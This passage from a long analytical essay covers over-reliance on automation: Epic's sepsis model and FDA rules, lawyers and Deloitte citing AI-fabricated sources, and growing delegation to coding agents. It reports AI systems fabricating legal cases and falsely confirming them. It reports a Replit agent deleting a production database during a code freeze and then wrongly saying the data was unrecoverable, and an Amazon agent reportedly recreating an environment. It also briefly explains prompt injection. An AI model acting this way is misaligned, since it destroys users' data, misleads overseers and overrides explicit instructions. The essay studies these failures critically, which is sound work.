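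University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which Michigan researchers examined whether doctors could learn anything new from the model. When the researchers used only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. One would expect this result from a model trained to predict doctors' own actions.

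### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, as STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents.

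*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the new version, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had first trained the model on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each system to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they studied.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Share of alerted patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
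|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site and kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic therefore seems to have largely fixed the flaw in the original.

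The exclusions in the last column make the results look better than they are. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 70 per cent of cases remained, and the model caught 60 per cent of those, or about 42 per cent of all cases.

False alarms also remain common, because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, 4.1 per cent of the patients studied had sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of those without it. The share of alerted patients who had sepsis was therefore

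(0.60 × 0.041) ÷ (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) ≈ 0.13

To find one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the health system.

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. For over five months in 2024, the software scored patients without showing the results to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores with three common definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, the model caught 82 per cent of cases under the definition it was trained on. But it flagged 21 per cent of all encounters, and 11 per cent of those flagged had sepsis.

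The silent test avoided a problem with evaluating a live model. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition researchers use for sepsis, so the model can look more accurate because staff responded to it. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely at their sites.

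A meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, found that Epic's sepsis model had an average AUC of only 0.65. But most of the studies it covers, which were published between 2018 and August 2025, tested the original version of the model, so the result is weak evidence about the new version.

### What followed from the first choice

Many organizations kept using the original model after evidence against it was published. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, more than 100 organizations still ran the original, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new one. Michigan used the original to trigger alerts until it switched in November 2024, over three years after its own researchers had published their results. The hospital may reasonably have thought a weak alert was better than none, or it may have tuned the alert in the meantime.

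By then hospitals had built routines around the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems depended on the models for clinical care and could not turn the alerts off. When the health systems changed versions, they kept the same workflow and replaced only the model.

Making the alerts useful took work that was not part of the original decision. STAT's investigation found that some hospitals reported benefits after refining the model, which took at least a year. Bjarnason, in *AI in healthcare*, describes a health system that had about 30 false alarms for each true one and moved the alerts to a dedicated team, which monitored them and contacted the wards. A hospital cannot simply copy another's settings. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60 per cent of the same cases at Michigan, while Michigan's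 threshold of 14 would produce many more alerts at Emory.

A hospital can turn off the sepsis model's alerts, and some did, but leaving Epic is much harder. The hospital would have to move its patients' records, rebuild its connections to laboratories and pharmacies, and retrain nearly all its staff, so a poor sepsis model would almost never be reason enough to leave. A hospital that wants another company's model will probably run it within Epic's system. Singh credited Epic with letting outside developers run their models there, but argued that a company that controls the platform and also sells its own models deserves closer scrutiny.

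Hospitals that used the original model shared its errors because the weights were the same everywhere, just as banks shared the errors of the Gaussian copula. The size of the errors varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

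Local training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At Mass General Brigham, Epic still defined the model's structure and inputs, and every hospital that follows Epic's advice has the same blind spot in the first hour. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because hundreds of hospitals could learn of its problems from one study at Michigan, and Epic could offer all of them the same fix.

### Lock-in or sensitive dependence

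The history of the sepsis model is mostly ordinary lock-in, or path dependence. Sensitive dependence requires a small early difference, and buying a records system is too big a decision to count as one. Hospital executives know it will bind them for years, even if they aren't thinking about sepsis alerts when they sign.

Epic's use of billing codes is a better candidate. A few developers made that technical choice once, and it affected care at hundreds of hospitals. It resembles the approval of the DC-9's jackscrew, which carried over to later aircraft. But the weakness of this choice was foreseeable, since Singh described the inaccuracy of billing codes as well recognized.

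The differences among the four health systems in 2026 do not show sensitive dependence either. Their AUCs and thresholds varied widely, but their patients also differed, with sepsis rates from 2.2 to 7.1 per cent. Before signing a contract, a hospital can limit lock-in by asking who will test the vendor's models and how easily it could replace them with a rival's.

### Which tools the FDA reviews

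Hospitals might have expected a regulator to test the model first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices in the United States, including some software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two FDA officials, explains how the agency applies these criteria and uses a sepsis alert as an example.

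| Exempt software must | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | Passes |
| Display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms and certain test results | Passes |
| Support a clinician with recommendations, without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Fails |
| Let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

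The last criterion reflects concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This tendency grows when there is no time to check the suggestion. The FDA will not enforce its device rules against software that estimates the long-term risk of a heart problem from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will still regulate the same software if the software predicts an event within 24 hours.

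Under the FDA's interpretation, software like Epic's is a device. Yet the FDA first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in April 2024, according to a news report listed in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency an Epic Deception*. Both versions of Epic's model were already in use by then. The interpretation also has limited force because the FDA's guidance is not binding, as the agency notes in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In this case, the protective structure was more a check that hospitals could wrongly assume someone had carried out than one that had weakened.

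The FDA set out a strict reading of the criteria in 2022 and defended it in January 2025, when it rejected a citizen petition. In 2026 it relaxed some of those positions, as National Law Review points out. It stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, though urgency still counts under the fourth. It also decided not to enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

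FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), found it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. But the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), saw no fundamental deregulation, and sepsis alerts stayed on the list of devices.

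### Approving changes in advance

Developers and hospitals often need to retrain AI models. If every significant change required a new application for device review, a company might keep an outdated model in use to avoid the delay. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device itself. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but needs one for a significant change outside the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

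Epic's second version shows why such flexibility is useful. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, so hundreds of hospitals may end up with different versions, and the FDA could hardly review each one from scratch. A plan could instead specify the data a hospital must use and the accuracy its version must reach. The case for exempting simpler tools is similar, since a doctor who can check a recommendation provides some protection, and reviewing every such tool would delay useful ones. But Epic released the better sepsis model without waiting for FDA clearance, and over 100 organizations stayed with the old one, so regulation was not what kept the new one out of many hospitals.

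A plan approved in advance can also allow decrementalism if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a model starts with an AUC of 0.85 and the plan lets each update score up to 0.01 lower than its predecessor. After ten permitted updates, the AUC could be 0.75. If the plan compared every update with the original, the AUC could never fall below 0.84. For exempt software, no regulator sets either limit, so the hospital has to do its own checks. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly start using sepsis prediction tools without such checks.

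## Why people relied on AI text with invented sources

Hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model without testing it could at least read the vendor's accuracy figures. Lawyers and consultants who used chatbots for research often had little besides the wording of the answers by which to judge them, and some cited nonexistent court decisions and books in official documents. Applying local rationality, the principle that a decision made sense to the person who made it, requires working out what these people believed when they decided how much to check.

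### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and he had limited access to federal cases through Fastcase, his firm's research service.

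He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family but had never used. He later testified that he assumed it was "like a super search engine". Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes his prompts, which first asked ChatGPT to argue his side and later told it to "show me more cases". A search engine returns nothing when it finds no matching case, but a language model composes likely text, so it can produce something in the form of a case whether or not one exists.

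Schwartz found two of the cases on Fastcase but could not find *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to access, and told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up." It is unclear from his testimony whether he made this search before he filed the brief on 1 March 2023 or only afterwards. Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar, looked at none of the cases, and trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years.

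On 15 March Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the brief. When the court demanded copies in April, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. In the *Varghese* excerpt, a claim about a wrongful death became one about an overbooked flight. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". He first implied that such answers had misled him, then said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the cases were invented. Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

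### The growth in such filings

Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the case in 2023, expected the publicity to keep other professionals from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post linking to a database of the same name kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The database mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on "hallucinated" material, meaning content that an AI model made up. Some of these people were lawyers and others represented themselves.

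The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin's page, and the last from the software vendor Vaquill AI.

| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

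The total is still rising quickly, but the pace has been steady since December 2025. Part of the growth may come from better detection. The database also has the same gap as accident reports. It leaves out AI-assisted filings without a known error, so it cannot provide an error rate.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a recent trademark dispute in the same federal court as Mata's. In that case, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a brief he proposed to file while the matter was pending. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in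 fees and costs.

Some users may not have meant to use a chatbot. In October 2026 two High Court judges in London recorded that a prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent decision when she decided to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) repeats The Guardian's understanding that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. According to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, the prosecution service already required staff to review AI output. Staff can easily overlook such a rule when AI text appears among ordinary search results.

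### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Deloitte Australia traced the errors in a government report to what looked like clerical work. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Cyber Daily reported that Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem after finding more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of the references.

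In a letter to the Department of Finance that September, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project. The team used it to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". For the citations, staff gave the tool their full source list and draft citations. The client had approved AI only for technical work such as reading code, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

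The letter said that staff had been trained to compare AI output with its sources, and that their review had corrected some errors and missed others. But in October, Deloitte (2025) apologized to the employment department, and the firm's chief executive wrote that appropriate review processes "were not followed on this occasion". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and they call for different remedies. Staff who miss errors during a review need a better method, whereas more time or closer supervision would help if they skipped the review.

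Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 (about US$290,000) fee (Newsday, 2025). The refund was the final instalment, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The department published a corrected version of the report in October 2025 and corrected it again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Deloitte said the changes did not affect its findings (Fortune, 2025). That may be true of its analysis of the computer system, but a corrected footnote does not show whether anyone had used the original source.

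### What each person knew

| Person and time | Knew or believed | Wanted | Attended to | Missing signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, while writing the brief | ChatGPT was a kind of search engine | Federal cases that Fastcase did not give him | Cases that supported his argument | A well-known earlier case of this kind, and any obvious difference between real and invented citations |
| LoDuca, before signing | Schwartz's work was reliable | To file the brief | Style and grammar | Any note of where the cases came from |
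| Deloitte's team, before publication | AI output needed checking, but the tool had the full source list | Citations in a consistent style | Probably format more than content | Any obvious difference between real and invented references |
| *Flycatcher*'s lawyer, after the judge's first order | His brief had contained false citations | To rescue the motion and avoid sanctions | Unclear from his testimony | None |

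Because those signals were missing, the first three people's reliance was understandable for a time. Schwartz's stopped being understandable no later than 15 March 2023, when Avianca's lawyers said they could not find the cases. The *Flycatcher* lawyer's later filings are much harder to explain this way, because the judge had already told him what was wrong.

### When skipping a check looks reasonable

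Suppose that checking a citation takes 15 minutes, or 0.25 hours, and that an error nobody catches costs 20 hours of corrections and hearings. If p is the chance that the citation is false, skipping the check saves time on average when

p × 20 < 0.25

which means when p is below 1 in 80.

| Chance that a citation is false | Average loss from skipping the check | Net result of skipping |
|---|---|---|
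| 1 in 200 | 6 minutes | Saves 9 minutes |
| 1 in 80 | 15 minutes | Breaks even |
| 1 in 20 | 60 minutes | Loses 45 minutes |

A user who believes the rate is 1 in 200 will skip the check and expect to save nine minutes each time. If the true rate is 1 in 20, skipping the check loses 45 minutes on average, even though the user reasoned correctly from the rate they believed.

The true rate may well be above the break-even point of 1 in 80. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools, even though those tools retrieve documents before they write. Newer tools may do better, and the share of faulty answers differs from the share of false citations. But even the lower rate would have to fall more than tenfold to reach the break-even point.

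The calculation assumes that a check catches every error. Looking up whether a case exists is quicker than reading it, but catches fewer errors. Castel found that nearly all the real decisions in the Mata brief failed to support the points Schwartz cited them for.

It also assumes that the user bears the whole loss. Avianca's lawyers and the court spent their own time looking for the invented cases. If the user loses only 5 of the 20 hours, the break-even point moves to 1 in 20, so even a user who knows that the true rate is 1 in 20 gains nothing personally by checking. Orders to pay the other side's fees shift some of the loss back to the person who skipped the check.

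### Why the believed rate stays low

Schwartz wrote that the invented cases had captions, the names of judges from the correct locations, and analysis that "sounded authentic". Such details used to be fairly good evidence, because inventing a convincing judgment took more work than finding a real one. Suppose that 1 citation in 20 is false, that every real one looks right, and that only a tenth of the false ones do. Among the citations that look right, the share of false ones is then

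(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 190. If a chatbot makes every false citation look right too, the share stays at 1 in 20. A reader who still judges citations by their appearance will underestimate the risk by a factor of almost ten and stop checking.

A run of good results adds to this confidence without justifying it. If 1 in 20 citations is faulty, ten in a row will all be sound about 60 per cent of the time. Schwartz had found two sound citations, but by the rule of three, a user would need to check about 240 without finding an error to rule out an error rate above 1 in 80. At 15 minutes each, that would take 60 hours.

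Users who stop checking citations don't get even that evidence, because a false citation they never look up seems like another success. The same imbalance in feedback made longer greasing intervals look safe at Alaska Airlines.

Checking AI text with the same kind of tool provides less assurance than it seems to. Schwartz got confirmation from ChatGPT that a source it had invented was real, and 14 invented cases remained in the *Flycatcher* brief after three AI reviews. Opposing lawyers may also become a weaker check if they depend on AI themselves. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers on both sides of a dispute after finding that both were using AI to argue it.

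### Explaining and excusing

Local rationality can sound like an excuse for negligence. If skipping the check made sense to Schwartz, it may seem unfair to punish him, and almost any careless person could make the same defence.

The defence fails because a person's belief about the error rate can explain why they skipped a check, but it excuses them only if the belief was reasonable for someone with their job and duties. American negligence law contains a similar distinction. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Their own optimism about that probability does not decide whether they were negligent.

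Explaining why people relied on invented sources is useful for preventing it from happening again. Schwartz's firm expanded its Fastcase subscription and arranged training on AI, which made sense regardless of what he deserved. But such explanations rely partly on what people say about their own beliefs, and Judge Castel rejected as "highly dubious" Schwartz's claim that until May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases.

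Courts generally accept the use of AI, but not a failure to verify its output. Both Castel and Failla wrote that lawyers may use AI for research. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also requires a reasonable inquiry before filing.

Careless research can break that rule without leading to a penalty. A judge who considers sanctions on her own initiative must find bad faith, and Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would not have been enough. Schwartz met that standard through conscious avoidance, because he knew facts that made it very likely that two cases did not exist and avoided confirming that they didn't. LoDuca had made no inquiry. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first gets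 21 days to withdraw the filing. Castel also wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April.

Ignorance has become a weaker defence as warnings have spread. In 2023, Judge Castel called the fake cases unprecedented. In 2026, Judge Failla found that the *Flycatcher* lawyer knew or was aware of a high probability that the way he used AI would produce faulty citations.

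Appeal judges have also held a court's own work to a strict standard. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people. The district court said the errors were clerical and did not affect its reasoning. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

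## Coding agents and the growth of delegated work

The lawyers who cited invented cases decided each time whether to check a citation. Software developers who use AI often decide only once whether to check its work, by changing a setting that then applies to everything the AI component does. Delegation means giving an AI component a task, or a permission to act, that a person held before, and programmers have delegated a great deal in about five years.

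### From finishing a line to working unattended

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, suggested the rest of a line or a short function while a developer typed. By 2025 several companies were selling coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands until it finishes a task.

| Step | Permission the AI component gains | What the person stops doing |
|---|---|---|
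| Completing a line | To suggest text at the cursor | Typing the line |
| Writing a function | To propose a block of code from a description | Working out the code |
| Editing a repository (all of a project's files) | To change many files at once | Deciding where each change goes |
| Running commands | To start programs, install software and delete files | Typing each command, but not approving it |
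| Working for hours unattended | To act without asking | Approving each action and watching the result |

Each step looks small next to the one before, as decrementalism would predict. A developer who already accepts whole functions gives up little by letting an agent put them in the right files. But the fourth step, letting the agent run commands, is larger than it looks. Until then, the tool only produces text, which a developer can read and discard before it has any effect. A command takes effect as soon as it runs, so reviewing it afterwards cannot prevent damage such as a deleted database.

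Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has since added a mode in which another AI model handles the approvals. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean they get little practice at refusing requests.

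### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements, covering millions of interactions. It measures work in "turns", which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action run without approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
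| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

Most turns are much shorter. The median is about 45 seconds and hardly changed over those months. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

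Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But unlike an approval, an interruption comes only once the action has started. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer's account of an agent that deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes. The account comes from a single Reddit post, since removed, but if it is accurate, the developer had very little time to interrupt. Experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption, and the data don't show how many of those turns anyone was watching.

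Another weakness of the comparison is that its heaviest users may have trusted the agent more than others from the start. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It judged that 73 per cent had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones, where step-by-step approval takes the most effort. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and, for privacy reasons, could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

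### A company that doubled its output

AI developers also publish figures on how much of their own code AI writes, but outsiders cannot check these figures. Google's chief executive told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell coding tools. They may count AI-written code differently, and their figures do not measure how carefully anyone read it.

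Independent researchers obtained better data from an unnamed mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

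| Measure | Before the rollout | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. With their strictest controls, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to AI use itself. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of changes that did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

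Human review thinned out because there was so much more code, not because reviewers worked less or treated AI's work more lightly. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. These figures imply that the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), and the number with no human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9). When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

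*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The typical rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the data by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30 per cent for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", whose work shows heavy automation. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's work in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so much of the shortfall in review predates the agents.

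*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes, most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did, though one would expect a careful reviewer to take longer with them.

### Eroded margin or justified trust

These measurements fit two explanations. Developers may have eroded a safety margin because nothing bad had happened yet, or they may have relaxed their checks because the tools had become more reliable.

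Some evidence suggests that users' trust in coding agents is justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. By the rule of three, 50 sessions without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, a disaster rate above about 1 in 17 sessions, and 750 rule out a rate above 1 in 250. A user with the longer record therefore also has good reason to be more confident, but not to assume that the rate is below 1 in 250.

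The timing of the change is harder to explain by better tools alone. If users were responding to more capable models, the longest turns should have jumped when Anthropic released one, but they rose smoothly. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already handle more freedom than people gave them. The rise would also have been smooth if each uneventful week had made users a little more confident, whatever the real risk. He et al. could not isolate the effect of new models either. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real release dates.

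A stable revert rate does not settle the matter, because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. The merge rate says even less, since reviewers who look less closely will merge more. An example with invented catch rates shows what is missing. Suppose that a human reviewer who writes a comment catches half of the serious defects, that one who approves silently catches none, and that AI reviewers catch a share a of the defects in the changes they review. If human and AI reviewers miss defects independently, the share that gets through is

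(1 − human coverage × 0.5) × (1 − AI coverage × a)

The coverage figures come from the table above: 39 and 19 per cent before the rollout, and 21 and 84 per cent after it.

| Share of defects AI reviewers catch (a) | Get through before | Get through after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 78% | 78% |
| 40% | 74% | 59% |

On these assumptions, the company's margin shrinks if its AI reviewers catch less than 15 per cent of defects and grows if they catch more. The true catch rate could be low if AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors that AI authors make, just as banks with the same model made the same mistakes. Nobody can tell from the revert rate whether the margin is shrinking or growing, because even in the worst row the share of defective changes rises by only about a ninth. Even if that share stays the same, the company releases about three times as many defects, because it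 merges about three times as many changes.

A blind audit would distinguish between the two explanations. Experienced engineers would search a random sample of merged changes from before and after the rollout for serious defects, without knowing when each change was merged or who reviewed it. If serious defects per change stayed level or fell while human review declined, the trust was justified. If they rose while the revert rate stayed flat, the margin had eroded. The company could also plant known defects in test changes and count how many its reviewers catch, which would measure a directly.

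Even without an audit, the order of events is some evidence of whether the company was learning from data. The largest shift to automated review followed a productivity target, and He and colleagues describe no earlier measurement of what the AI reviewers could catch. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

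### Rehberger's argument about vendors

In an essay quoted by Willison (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's account of Challenger to the companies that sell AI products, which he thinks have already normalized a deviation. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, and the model does not always follow its instructions. Attackers can make it less reliable still through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Vendors nevertheless let its output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, and Rehberger says vendors therefore confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Because "it worked last time", they become less careful or drop human oversight.

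His point about attackers is the most persuasive. If nobody has seriously attacked an agent, ten thousand uneventful sessions are little evidence of how it will behave under attack, just as 24 shuttle flights in milder weather were little evidence of how a launch would go at 31°F. Unlike the weather, an attacker can also look for the conditions under which an agent fails.

The comparison with Vaughan is weaker in other respects. NASA and Thiokol started with a standard, that hot gas must not touch the seals, and moved away from it through formal reviews. Coding agents never had an equally clear standard. The closest equivalent is the rule that a person approves each action, and vendors have not hidden the danger of dropping it. Anthropic's setting for turning off all permission requests has the word "dangerously" in its name. People who switch it on may understand the risk and accept it,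 as the quants did with the Gaussian copula. Some vendors also replace approvals with limits on what an agent can access.

Willison has worried for some time that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes a loss big enough to make headlines. Normalization would explain this indifference, but so would a risk that really is small. Rehberger's essay includes no failure rate that would help decide between the two explanations.

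### Replit's deleted database

Most failures that have made headlines so far involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025), citing his social media posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then produced an incorrect message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

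The agent also generated an apology stating that it had "panicked". The apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it is true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation, confirming that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on. He wrote that this "should never be possible".

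Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in words, and the agent still had permission to delete data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation and the planning mode limit what the agent can do instead of relying on it to follow instructions. The case involves little drift, because Replit released the agent without separate databases rather than removing the separation gradually, much as Uber's cars ran from the start with Volvo's braking system switched off.

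### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon is a harder case because the company and the press disagree about what happened. In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, failed in one region. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says Amazon had launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July and wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use it every week. Anonymous employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to TechTarget's account of the newspaper's report.

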